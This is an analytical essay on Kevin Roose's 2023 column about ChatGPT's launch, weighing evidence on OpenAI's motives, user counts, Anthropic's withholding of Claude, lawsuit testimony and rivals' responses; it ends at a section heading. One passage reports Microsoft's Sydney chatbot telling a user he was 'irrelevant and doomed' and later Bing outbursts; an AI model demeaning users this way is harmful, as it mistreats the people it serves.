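# Kevin Roose's "How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race" (2023)

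## What the column reported in February 2023

On 3 February 2023 the New York Times published "How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race", a column by Kevin Roose about the chatbot ChatGPT and its maker, the San Francisco company OpenAI. Roose reported that OpenAI's leaders had released ChatGPT quickly, using an older model instead of their best one, mainly because they did not want rivals to upstage them. He also described how other companies had sped up their own AI work in the two months since its release. Roose, who writes about technology for the Times, later reported on current and former employees who wanted more transparency and protection for whistle-blowers in *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘reckless’ Race for Dominance* (Roose, 2024).

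OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab with money from Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and other technology investors, and added a for-profit arm in 2019. It is best known for its large language models, AI systems that can write and converse because they have learned to predict what comes next in a text. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, a Fortune article published nine days before the column, explains that developers train these models by running a very large neural network over a huge library of human writing, from which the network builds a map of how likely words are to appear together in a given context. When ChatGPT went online on 30 November 2022, VentureBeat reported that it belonged to the GPT-3.5 series. In late January 2023, Kahn described the stronger GPT-4 as still in testing, with a release likely that year.

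### The story in order

Hernández (2023) gives the fullest retelling, in Spanish, on a website of the National Autonomous University of Mexico under the column's own title, *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*. Hernández uses model names loosely, writing "ChatGPT-4" for GPT-4, but the sequence of events is clear enough. In this account, OpenAI had spent months testing and adjusting GPT-4, which was strikingly good at writing essays and solving hard coding problems, and planned to bring it to market. Then senior executives changed their minds because they worried that rival companies might release their own chatbots. OpenAI instead released an improved version of an older model and hoped to use the public's reactions to improve the next models.

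The mood inside OpenAI before the launch was sceptical. Meta, which owns Facebook, had already released a chatbot that had gone badly. ChatGPT's popularity surprised OpenAI. It had more than 30 million users within two months, and Roose noted that Instagram took almost a year to reach its first 10 million. People used ChatGPT to write poetry, build apps and hold improvised therapy sessions. Computing power ran short, and OpenAI began to sell a $20 monthly subscription to offset its costs. Staff described the chatbot as a breakthrough that had also caused problems. It gave wrong and biased answers, and American schools were trying to stop large numbers of students from handing in machine-written homework. Some executives feared that too much publicity would invite regulation or inflate expectations of later products.

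The success also made OpenAI one of the most powerful companies in Silicon Valley. Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion over several years and planned to put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing. Google sped up work on its own AI products. Roose cited a Reuters report that Baidu, the Chinese technology giant, was preparing a chatbot similar to ChatGPT. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, was close to raising about $300 million. Roose described these events as part of a longer change at OpenAI, which had set out to make advanced AI safe and aligned with human values and had grown more competitive as the field did.

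### Why OpenAI launched, and what the launch set off

Roose argues that fear of rivals caused the launch of ChatGPT, and that the launch caused an A.I. arms race. These claims need different kinds of evidence because the first is about motive and the second is about effect.

Only people who took part in the decision, or heard about it from those who did, can say what motivated it. Hernández attributes the column's inside account to OpenAI employees but names none of them. Roose's user figures also came from two unnamed people. Reporters often have no other way to learn about a company that limits what its staff may tell the press, and such sources can be right. But readers cannot judge how close these sources were to the decision, or whether the executives themselves would have given rivals as their main reason.

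OpenAI (2022) publicly gave a different reason, writing in its launch post that it was introducing ChatGPT "to get users' feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses". It called the release a research preview, its term for a public release that it presents as an experiment rather than a finished product. (The often-repeated phrase "low-key research preview" comes from a later account, which Willison (2023) quoted in November 2023.) OpenAI also described ChatGPT as a step in its "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing AI systems in stages so that developers and society can learn from each one.

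OpenAI's executives spoke to Kahn on the record, and they did not cite rivals in explaining the launch. A team began building the chatbot in early 2022 to improve the company's language models, on the idea that constant feedback from conversation would indicate when the software had done well. Test users did not take to it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that they didn't know what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions but also ran into trouble, partly because it lacked the right data. Brockman described releasing the general chatbot to the public as almost a last resort, and he had doubts about whether it would work.

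These explanations can all be true. A wish for feedback explains why OpenAI would release an older model to the public before GPT-4, but not why it rushed. Fear of rivals explains the rush, though money would too. Kahn noted that a cynic might connect the timing with the large funding round OpenAI was in the middle of, and OpenAI replied that the timing was a coincidence.

Another piece of testimony in Kahn's article favours Roose's reading. A former employee said that OpenAI had restricted access to its image generator DALL-E 2 for fear of misuse, then quickly dropped the restriction once Midjourney and Stability AI released competing products. OpenAI disputed this and said that careful testing had given it confidence in its safety systems. The source is again anonymous and was discussing a different product, but the alleged behaviour is the kind that Roose described. It also took place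 a few months earlier and was reported by a different journalist.

The effect thesis looks better documented, because investments and product plans leave a public record. But that record mostly shows that Microsoft, Google, Baidu and Anthropic acted after November 2022, and they might have done some of the same things anyway. Accounts from people inside the rival companies are better evidence of cause. A week before the column, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) carried a report that drew on interviews with six current and former Google and Meta employees. It described pressure to move faster because of the attention ChatGPT was getting, possibly at the expense of safety. One of the six said Meta staff had circulated memos asking the company to speed up its approval process for AI. Google had issued a "code red", an internal emergency in which a company moves staff to answer a competitor. Writers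 on AI policy call this sort of pressure race dynamics, in which each developer moves faster, or takes less care, because it expects the others to do so.

"Kicked off" is a strong phrase, given earlier events. Kahn traces OpenAI's origin to a dinner in July 2015 where Sam Altman, now its chief executive, Musk and others worried that Google would be first to develop artificial general intelligence and would monopolise it. Google had already bought the AI lab DeepMind. Microsoft had put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019 and a further $2 billion, undisclosed at the time, before the deal of January 2023. Roose was also not the first to speak of an arms race. Gordon (2023), in *ChatGPT is a salvo in a growing generative A.I. ‘arms race’*, quoted the stock analyst Dan Ives using the term on 17 January. There it meant the contest between the United States and China, and Gordon's examples included American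 limits on chip exports from October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out.

The two theses are also in some tension. If OpenAI rushed because it feared being upstaged, it was already racing, so ChatGPT cannot have started the race from nothing. The theses are easier to reconcile on a weaker reading, in which a contest that a few companies had been running largely out of public view became public and involved far more money and haste. A list of what rivals did next cannot show whether that would have happened without ChatGPT.

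### Thirty million users or a hundred million

Roose reported that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and roughly five million visits a day, attributing both numbers to "two people with knowledge of the figures". These numbers are much lower than the ones most people remember. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison quoted the sentence containing them on 19 February.

The day before the column appeared, the Reuters report *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) gave the familiar figure of 100 million monthly active users, meaning different people who used ChatGPT at least once in January. The figure was an estimate by analysts at the Swiss bank UBS. They used data from Similarweb, a company that estimates website traffic, which put the January average at about 13 million unique visitors a day.

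Others repeated the estimate with more certainty. Fortune (2023) wrote the same day that more than 100 million monthly active users "have experimented with ChatGPT". In April, *ChatGPT*, an academic paper on the ethics of the chatbot by Sison, Daza and colleagues (2023), cited Roose for OpenAI's market value of nearly $30 billion, but took the 100 million figure from a newsletter and called it a record.

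It is not clear how UBS got from 13 million visitors a day to 100 million users a month. In *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits*, Similarweb's post about the estimate, Carr says only that UBS relied "in part" on Similarweb's data. The two figures imply that the average user came on about four days of the month, which is plausible but is an assumption about habits rather than a count of people. Carr also gives 25 million as the number of daily visits in the headline but as the number of daily visitors in the text. Only the headline can be right, since on the busiest day, 31 January, the site had 28 million visits from 15.7 million visitors.

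The two accounts disagree about daily visits as well as users. Similarweb's *ChatGPT Topped 1 Billion Visits in February* gives 616 million visits for January, or about 20 million a day, four times what Roose's sources said. The gap in users is a little over threefold. Even if Roose's sources were using older data, that would not explain the gap in visits, because Similarweb's December total of 266 million still comes to more than eight million a day. Perhaps the two sides counted different things. Carr mentions that many people who went to the site in those weeks met a notice that it was overloaded. Similarweb could have counted them as visits while OpenAI, looking at conversations on its own servers, did not. This is a guess, and neither side published a definition that would test it.

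Willison (2023) found the lower figure "much more reliable" because Similarweb estimates traffic from what some browser extensions report, whereas people with knowledge of OpenAI's figures would be passing on a count. This is a good reason, and Carr's post supports it with a disclaimer that Similarweb's data include estimations and extrapolations. (Willison attributes the 100 million to Similarweb, but UBS did the last step of the estimate.) It is unclear from the sentence Willison quotes whether the "users" in the lower figure were everyone who had ever signed up or those active in the past month. If they were everyone who had signed up, the gap between that figure and the UBS estimate would be even wider.

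The research group AI Impacts disagreed, though less firmly. Its *How popular is ChatGPT?* traced the 100 million figure through news coverage to Similarweb and considered it reasonable to accept for the time being, while mentioning in a footnote that others suspected an overestimate inferred from site visits. It disputed the claim that ChatGPT's growth was a record, since the mobile game Pokémon GO had grown substantially faster in 2016. The UBS analysts' own remark, that in 20 years they "cannot recall a faster ramp in a consumer internet app", was more careful than the headlines it produced. AI Impacts added that Pokémon GO had months of publicity before its release, while ChatGPT apparently had none.

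Later announcements do not settle which figure is right for January 2023. Altman said in November 2023 that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly active users, as Verdict reported, but a weekly count from ten months later is compatible with either figure. By August 2024 the count was 200 million, and Willison (2024) remarked on how seldom OpenAI released such numbers. The insiders' figure for January 2023 is better sourced, though the UBS figure is more clearly defined, and the smaller of the two is enough to support Roose's argument. Thirty million people in two months was already well beyond what OpenAI had prepared for. Kahn reports that Altman said at an event for investors in mid-January that he would have expected about a tenth of the response.

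## How later accounts changed the story of the launch

Others at OpenAI also expected a much smaller response than ChatGPT got. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel described the launch in The Atlantic in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board fired Altman, and Willison (2023) quoted the passage. They reported that many employees not directly involved in the launch, including people in safety roles, did not realise it had happened. According to one employee, some of those who did know started a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000. Brockman tweeted that it had reached a million users within five days. The phrase "low-key research preview" became a joke inside the company, and employees put it on laptop stickers.

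These bets are a little hard to reconcile with Roose's account, in which executives hurried because they feared that rivals would upstage them. Being first seems to matter little if hardly anyone will use the product. Perhaps the people who bet didn't set the launch date. A company may also want investors and researchers to see it as first, even if it doesn't expect many users. The bets do make it very unlikely that OpenAI meant to set off an industry-wide race, since even the highest guess was too low by a factor of more than ten.

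The detail about safety staff does not establish that OpenAI skipped its safety checks, because employees could have tested the model beforehand and still missed its release. The article's timing also matters. Willison, in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, took the article as strong support for the theory that the board fired Altman because of deep disagreements over commercial speed and safety research. Employees who had taken a side in that dispute had a reason to remember the launch as an early case of it, but no such reason to make up a betting pool.

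### What OpenAI's staff said about the decision

People at OpenAI also said under their own names that they had expected little. Willison (2025) collected several of their statements for ChatGPT's third anniversary. On the day of the launch, Altman announced ChatGPT as an early demo with a lot of limitations. Brockman told Forbes in February 2023 that "None of us were that enamored by it". A month later John Schulman, who had worked on ChatGPT, told MIT Technology Review that he had expected it to gain a following but not to become mainstream. His colleague Sandhini Agarwal suggested that people who work on these models so much forget how surprising they can be to everyone else. All of them except Altman were speaking after the success, when modest expectations make a good story, but their statements agree with the bets.

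Forbes also dated OpenAI's detour into expert chatbots. Altman and his colleagues shelved the general chatbot in autumn 2022, then reversed that decision in November. By then the specialised versions had failed to catch on inside OpenAI, and tools such as the image generator Stable Diffusion had set off a boom in AI. On this account OpenAI went from shelving the chatbot to launching it within a month, which supports what Roose reported about haste. But the trigger was partly a general AI boom that OpenAI was missing, rather than a threat from one competitor with a chatbot.

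OpenAI's official reason, feedback from users, cannot account for the November reversal, because feedback had been the aim since the project began.

### The rumour about Anthropic

Hao named a more specific trigger in her book *Empire of AI* (May 2025). OpenAI's executives had heard rumours that Anthropic would soon release a chatbot, so they gave their staff two weeks to get ChatGPT out. Anthropic was not actually planning to release one soon.

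The book and the Atlantic article should not count as two independent sources, because the article already drew on Hao's research for the book. The book is more useful as a check on Roose's column. Hao, writing more than two years after Roose, also found that OpenAI had set the date out of fear of a rival, though the two reporters may have spoken to some of the same people. Her account is also compatible with the one in Forbes. The failure of the specialised chatbots would explain why OpenAI turned to the general one it already had, and the rumour would explain why it allowed only two weeks.

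Hao adds that the executives were right that Anthropic had a powerful chatbot but wrong about what it planned to do with it. Anthropic had finished training the chatbot, Claude, that summer, and anyone who heard about it could easily assume that a young company in need of money would put it on the market. The history between the companies cannot have helped. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had resigned from OpenAI in late 2020 with six senior colleagues, and seven more staff soon followed. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile in TIME, cites one person who spoke with Amodei at the time as saying that Amodei distrusted Altman and Brockman. After that split, neither company could easily ask about the other's plans or believe the answer.

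OpenAI sped up because it believed that Anthropic was about to release something, but Anthropic was deliberately waiting. Roose's thesis about motive still holds, because OpenAI's fear was real even though it was mistaken. But the launch differs from the usual picture of race dynamics, in which the rivals really are speeding up, and this makes it harder to argue that competition forced OpenAI to act. The launch also suggests that secrecy can be enough to produce a race, since a company that hides its plans leaves its rivals to guess at them, and a cautious rival will guess that the release is close.

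### Why Anthropic held Claude back

According to Perrigo, Anthropic was a start-up of roughly 50 people in the summer of 2022, and its staff were in awe of Claude, which they had just built. Amodei knew that releasing it could bring the company fame and money, but he chose to continue internal safety testing because he wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT some three months later. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," Amodei told Perrigo, "But it's not totally clear-cut." Perrigo thought the doubt understandable, since the race began anyway and the decision had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

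Amodei sounded a little surer by February 2026. On a podcast covered by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, he said Anthropic had worried that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. He said Anthropic felt free to release Claude after another company went first, and it did so in March 2023. He thought "probably the world gained a few months" from the wait, and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI.

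These recollections come from an interested party. Perrigo writes that many people in AI safety saw the decision to withhold Claude as a sign that Anthropic put safety ahead of money, and a company that competes on its reputation for caution gains from retelling it. Even acknowledging the commercial cost makes the restraint seem greater. Hao's book supports the claim that Anthropic was not about to release Claude, but it does not show that Amodei's reasons at the time were the ones he later gave. Perrigo's evidence on that point comes from Amodei and nine senior Anthropic employees.

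The "few months" also depend on generous assumptions. If Anthropic had released Claude as soon as it was ready, the race could have started about three months earlier, but only if a chatbot from a little-known start-up had caused the same frenzy as ChatGPT. And if the rumour is true that news of Claude made OpenAI launch sooner, the time lost should be subtracted from whatever the world gained from Anthropic's waiting.

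People who follow AI safety were arguing about this online in March 2023, two years before Hao's book. Some of them thought Anthropic deserved credit for passing up easy investment and publicity. One participant objected that OpenAI employees had heard about Claude's abilities anyway, so keeping it off the market might not have slowed anything. This person's best guess, with about 30% confidence, was that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a Claude demonstration.

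One participant replied that both things could be true, and ranked a developer's options by how much they speed up the field, from least to most: building nothing, building a system in complete secrecy, building one that competitors find out about, promoting one with public demonstrations, and releasing one to customers, with the publicity that brings. Anthropic fell in the middle of this scale, and OpenAI, which chose to release ChatGPT, was at the far end. Another participant accepted the ranking but warned against praising a company merely because worse options existed. This person added that leaks matter more than they might seem to, because knowing that something can be done is often most of what a competitor needs to copy it.

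Later evidence partly supports the sceptic. The claim that Claude inspired ChatGPT fits badly with the dates, since OpenAI's team started on its chatbot in early 2022 and Anthropic did not finish training Claude until the summer. But if Hao is right, talk about Claude affected when OpenAI released the chatbot it already had. Some of Anthropic's critics argue more broadly in Perrigo's profile that the company adds to dangerous competitive pressure by creating frontier models at all, whether or not it releases them.

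Amodei compared the choice he faced in 2022 to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory, in which two prisoners can each stay silent or betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both are worse off than if they had stayed silent. In Amodei's version, a company that takes risks gains in the market, while one that waits loses out.

Hao's account suggests a different game from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each prisoner does better by betraying the other even if the other stays silent. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 first, and changed course because of something it believed about Anthropic. If it would have kept to its plan had it known the truth, the two companies were in what game theorists call an assurance game, where each is willing to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. Better information would then have delayed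 the launch, perhaps until GPT-4 was ready. If Forbes had the main reason right, the truth about Anthropic might have made little difference, because OpenAI's specialised chatbots would still have failed and other companies' tools would still have been popular.

### Testimony in Musk's lawsuit

By 2026, some of those involved were testifying under oath. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland in late April 2026. On 6 May, the jury watched a video deposition by Helen Toner, one of the directors who had fired Altman. She said the nonprofit's board had learned of ChatGPT's launch through social media, not from the company's leaders, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She described this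 as part of a wider pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight.

Toner had told the same story on a podcast two years earlier, specifying that the board learned of the launch on Twitter, as Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter* (2024) reported. On this point, the trial put an existing claim under oath but added no new facts about the launch. "The board" must mean the directors who did not work at OpenAI, because Altman himself had a seat on it.

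Toner's testimony is about oversight, and it is consistent with several reasons for not telling the board about the launch. Executives in a two-week rush might not have stopped to consult the board. They might also have thought ChatGPT was a minor demo not worth mentioning, which the Atlantic account makes quite plausible, since many of OpenAI's own employees hadn't noticed the launch either. Or Altman might have deliberately withheld the news, as the pattern Toner described would suggest. In each case, the outside directors had no chance to ask beforehand whether the release might set off a race, and asking such questions was arguably a nonprofit board's job.

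When Altman testified on 12 May, he answered in general terms, saying that he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about what he called misunderstandings, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courthouse. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers worked hard to make him look unreliable, using testimony from Toner, the former chief technology officer Mira Murati and the co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, describes the most damaging part of Murati's deposition. Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, and she testified that she did not believe he was telling the truth. Her testimony is a reason to be wary of Altman's word on how OpenAI makes such decisions, but it concerned a model's safety review, not the launch of ChatGPT, and cannot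 show what he was thinking in November 2022.

Other witnesses showed that OpenAI was already thinking about rivals in 2018. Brockman testified that Musk left that year because he thought the company could not compete with Google. Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, described a staff meeting that February at which Musk seemed to want to race towards artificial general intelligence because he feared someone else would get there first and misuse it. Achiam told Musk that this was reckless, and Musk called him a jackass. At the next meeting Amodei, then still at OpenAI, gave Achiam a golden trophy shaped like a jackass and inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety."

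Achiam was hardly neutral about Musk, and he testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth more than $50 million. But he had no obvious reason to flatter Amodei, the head of a direct competitor, Anthropic. So the trophy is some of the better evidence that Amodei's dislike of racing was sincere and older than Claude. It doesn't explain why Anthropic held Claude back four years later.

According to KTVU's notes on the closing arguments, Altman explained that OpenAI dropped "open source" from its stated mission in 2022, the year of the launch, because being open would have sped up its competitors' progress. A company guarding its lead in this way could well have taken a rumour about Anthropic seriously.

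On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims against OpenAI. Musk said he would appeal. Because the ruling was about timing, the court did not have to decide which witnesses to believe, and the result neither supports nor undermines Toner's account of the launch.

### Roose's return to the subject

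Roose relied on unnamed OpenAI employees for the column. On 6 October 2026 he published *The AGI Chronicles*, a book on the wider contest. According to the publisher's description, the book draws on research memos, unpublished company papers and more than 150 interviews at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It is said to include new details about the disagreements that led Anthropic's founders to leave OpenAI, and new reporting on Altman's firing. The description does not mention the decision to launch ChatGPT or the rumour that Hao reported. Sources inside OpenAI and Anthropic would be well placed to say where that rumour came from and whether anyone at OpenAI tried to check it.

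## How Google, Microsoft and others responded

Google, Microsoft, Meta, Baidu and Anthropic all made large moves in AI within four months of ChatGPT's launch. The timing makes Roose's claim about effect plausible, but some of these companies had been preparing their moves for a long time. ChatGPT caused a step if the company would not have taken it otherwise, and hastened it if the company would have taken it later. It merely preceded a step that the company would have taken at about the same time anyway. On that test, the main steps look like this:

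| Date | Step | Role of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Google managers declare a code red | Caused it |
| January 2023 | Google speeds up its reviews of AI products | Caused it, together with Microsoft's plans |
| 23 January 2023 | OpenAI announces Microsoft's new investment | Preceded it |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard | Hastened it |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft launches the new Bing | Preceded it, and may have hastened it |
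| 24 February 2023 | Meta releases LLaMA to researchers | Preceded it |
| 14 March 2023 | Anthropic releases Claude | Hastened it |
| 16 March 2023 | Baidu unveils Ernie Bot | Probably hastened it |
| 21 March 2023 | Google opens Bard to the public | Hastened it |

### Google's code red

About two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Google employees asked their leaders about it at a company-wide meeting. Google already had a conversational model, LaMDA, announced in May 2021, but the public could try it only through three narrow demos in an app called AI Test Kitchen. 9to5Google's *Google looking into AI chat space for 2023* (2022) relays CNBC's report of the meeting. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, warned that such systems "can make stuff up". Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said Google had to be "bold and responsible", and that 2023 would be a "point of inflection" for AI in conversation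 and search. According to Entrepreneur, Dean also said that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation, but that it was "absolutely looking to get these things out into real products".

Google's caution turned to alarm within about ten days. On 22 December, SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) summarised a New York Times report that Google saw ChatGPT as a threat to its search business and that management had declared a code red. 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned* quotes the report as saying that Pichai had "upended the work of numerous groups". Teams were moving to new AI products ahead of a conference in May. ChatGPT's role as a cause is clearest here, because Google's managers named it as the reason and acted within weeks of its release.

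It is less clear who declared the code red. In 2023, after Bard's release, Pichai appeared on *Hard Fork*, the podcast Roose hosts with journalist Casey Newton. Search Engine Journal's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Talks Bard & The Future Of Search* quotes him as saying, "did I issue a code red? No". He conceded that other people had "probably sent emails saying there is a code red", and confirmed that he was urging teams to move fast. Fortune (2023) pointed out that April that he denied using the phrase himself but didn't deny that there had been a code red. Some later accounts, such as Goldman's (2025) *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, say Pichai declared it himself.

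The Decoder cites a Bloomberg report that Google wanted generative AI, which produces text or images, in every service with more than a billion users within months. Google gave one team 100 days to build a ChatGPT competitor, according to Quartz, summarising a Wired article based on interviews with more than 50 current and former employees. Sissie Hsiao, the executive in charge of the Gemini app, recalled that the company wanted "quality over speed, but fast". Managers told staff to work at "Bard speed", according to Victor's *Google’s ‘Wartime’ Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture*.

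Google also created a fast-track process for approving AI products, called the "Green Lane", according to an internal presentation that the New York Times described in January 2023. The process pushed the employees who check whether technology is fair and ethical to approve products more quickly. Teams developing AI would also find ways to do their own reviews, and Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted when releasing the technology. Altman tweeted that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and called this a disappointing "six-week development".

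Critics took the Green Lane, which loosened Google's review process, as a sign that competition was lowering safety standards. It is also good evidence that Google was reacting to competitors. Google could have moved up a launch date for many reasons, but its only obvious reasons to loosen reviews that winter were ChatGPT and the news that Microsoft would use similar technology in search.

### Bard, and when Google would have launched anyway

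Pichai announced Bard, a chatbot built on a lightweight version of LaMDA, on 6 February 2023. Bove (2023), in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*, reports that Google first gave it to "trusted testers" and promised a public release "in the coming weeks". An advertisement for Bard contained a wrong answer, which Hsiao later called "an innocent mistake". Google released Bard to the public in March, the same month OpenAI added GPT-4 to ChatGPT. According to an article excerpted by the AI Now Institute, which gave Bard as its example, ChatGPT "probably pushed others to deployment".

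Google was also under pressure from Microsoft that week. In *What Google’s AI Catch-Up Reveals*, Peers connected Google's announcement with both the excitement over ChatGPT and news coverage of Microsoft's plans for Bing and Word. Microsoft held its launch event for Bing the next day.

City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* reports Pichai's view that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have released its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He added that when ChatGPT came out, Google's version still had too many problems for people to accept it from Google. He was speaking in October 2025 at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce. (Goldman puts the conversation in September, but Salesforce's *Dreamforce 2025 Live Blog* (2025) has it in October.)

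Pichai's claim bears on what would have happened if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. He knew Google's plans and would have had to approve a launch. Google also had a model it could launch, and Dean had told staff in December 2022 that the company wanted such models in real products. If Pichai is right, a major company would have released a chatbot to the public in 2023 even without OpenAI, and ChatGPT made the race start earlier rather than causing it.

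But his estimate is hard to use. A few months after November 2022 is the spring of 2023, when Google released Bard. Taken literally, his estimate means ChatGPT made almost no difference to Google's release date, even though Google moved teams, set a 100-day deadline and sped up its reviews. Pichai gave a longer delay in an interview on John Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint, which The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) covered that April. According to the podcast's transcript, he imagined a parallel world in which Google shipped its product "nine months later or something like that". That would have been about August 2023, some five months after Bard's actual release. Pichai was speaking loosely both times, so the exact numbers shouldn't be given much weight, but the difference between his two answers is larger than the effect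 they are supposed to measure.

There are other reasons to discount the hindsight of Pichai, Google's chief executive. Many people think Google invented the technology behind ChatGPT and then missed its chance, and saying that Google was nearly there makes him look better. He also spoke after ChatGPT's success had made it clear that hundreds of millions of people would use a flawed chatbot. Before that, Google had kept LaMDA mostly to itself for a year and a half. Pichai told Collison that the early version he saw was too toxic to release. It lacked a full round of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. Without a competitor, Google could have spent much longer than nine months on these problems.

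Pichai also said at Dreamforce that he was excited when ChatGPT launched because he "knew the window had shifted", which counts against his own estimate. He presumably meant that the public had become willing to tolerate a chatbot that makes mistakes. Without ChatGPT, that change might not have happened, and Google would have stayed as worried about its reputation. Google's product schedules from the autumn of 2022 would be far better evidence than Pichai's recollections, but they are not public.

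### Microsoft's earlier start

Microsoft's investment is the weakest example of a response to ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022) relayed reports of the talks on 21 October 2022, nearly six weeks before ChatGPT's launch. On 10 January 2023, Fortune carried a report that the companies had been discussing the deal for months. Documents for investors had given the end of 2022 as the target for closing a deal. OpenAI announced the investment on 23 January, presenting it as a continuation of Microsoft's investments in 2019 and 2021. The deal came slightly later than planned, so ChatGPT does not seem to have hurried it. ChatGPT may have raised the price, but the October reports gave no amount or valuation for comparison.

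The plan for Bing also predated ChatGPT. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in *Meeting the AI moment* (2023) that a small group at the company had begun using similar OpenAI technology early in the summer of 2022. He recalled realising that "AI developments we had expected around 2033 would arrive in 2023 instead." According to the trade-press article *Microsoft: This is how we integrated ChatGPT-style tech into Bing search*, Jordi Ribas, who ran search and AI at Microsoft, said that OpenAI shared a "game changing" model more advanced than GPT-3.5 that summer, and that seeing it inspired his team to explore adding it to Bing.

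Smith and Ribas were both writing in February 2023, when Microsoft had good reason to present itself as a pioneer instead of a follower. Some evidence does not depend on their memories. Microsoft had been testing a chat feature codenamed Sydney in India since late 2020, using earlier models. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user there complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft acknowledged the tests and called Sydney a precursor to the new Bing.

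Microsoft launched the new Bing as a limited preview on 7 February, ten weeks after ChatGPT. It ran on an OpenAI model more powerful than ChatGPT's. It is not known when Microsoft would have launched it without ChatGPT. The company had tested chat in search for about two years without a wide release, and ChatGPT's popularity gave it a good reason to stop waiting. Users soon provoked the same kind of outbursts that testers in India had described, and Microsoft limited conversations to five turns per session. These problems also look like signs of haste, but Microsoft could have misjudged the product without rushing.

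At the launch event, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said, "A race starts today in terms of what you can expect," according to GeekWire. Newton quoted a shorter version, "The race starts today", in his newsletter Platformer. In his headline, he credited Microsoft with kickstarting the AI arms race, days after Roose had credited ChatGPT. The full quote is milder, since Nadella was talking partly about what customers could expect from search. He was less mild about Google, saying, "I want people to know that we made them dance" (Bove, 2023). Because Nadella was promoting a product, his words are poor evidence that a race began that day, but they do show that he wanted Google to react and Microsoft to get the credit.

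Microsoft's early start weakens the case that ChatGPT alone caused Google's hurry. Even without the launch that Roose described, Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI would probably have led at some point to a Bing with an OpenAI model in it, which Google would have had to compete with. By April 2023, according to Fortune, Samsung was considering replacing Google with Bing as the default search engine on its phones, which put a contract worth $3 billion a year at risk.

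### Meta, Baidu and Anthropic

On 24 February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models rather than a chatbot, to researchers who applied for access. Such models take months to develop, so Meta had probably begun the work before ChatGPT appeared. The newsletter hi, tech. quotes Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, as saying that Google and Meta both had "a lot to lose by putting out systems that make stuff up". This explanation of why big companies had held back agrees with what Dean told Google's staff. It suggests that caution about reputation, more than any lack of technology, had kept them out of the market.

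Baidu unveiled Ernie Bot on 16 March. It had been developing its Ernie language models since 2019, but the reports in January had described a chatbot like ChatGPT, and the timing suggests that ChatGPT at least hastened Ernie Bot.

Anthropic had been holding Claude back and released it on 14 March, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. If Amodei's account is right, ChatGPT hastened the release by removing a reason to wait, though it had no part in creating Claude.

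### OpenAI's code red in 2025

Three years after ChatGPT alarmed Google, OpenAI grew alarmed about Gemini, Google's new name for Bard. In November 2025 Google released a new model, Gemini 3, across its products, including search. On 1 December Altman declared a code red in a memo to OpenAI's staff. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," he wrote, according to Goldman, who cited The Information. Gemini had reached 650 million monthly users in October. ChatGPT still had more, with 800 million a week, but OpenAI was losing money quickly and hoped to raise another $100 billion.

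Competition with Google led OpenAI to declare a "code red," and there is no dispute that Altman issued the order. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) drew on its own sources for the memo, in which Altman called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT. He also told staff to delay other projects, including advertising and autonomous AI agents. A week later OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said the code red would force the company to focus, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus*.

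## How the launch entered the debate about AI racing

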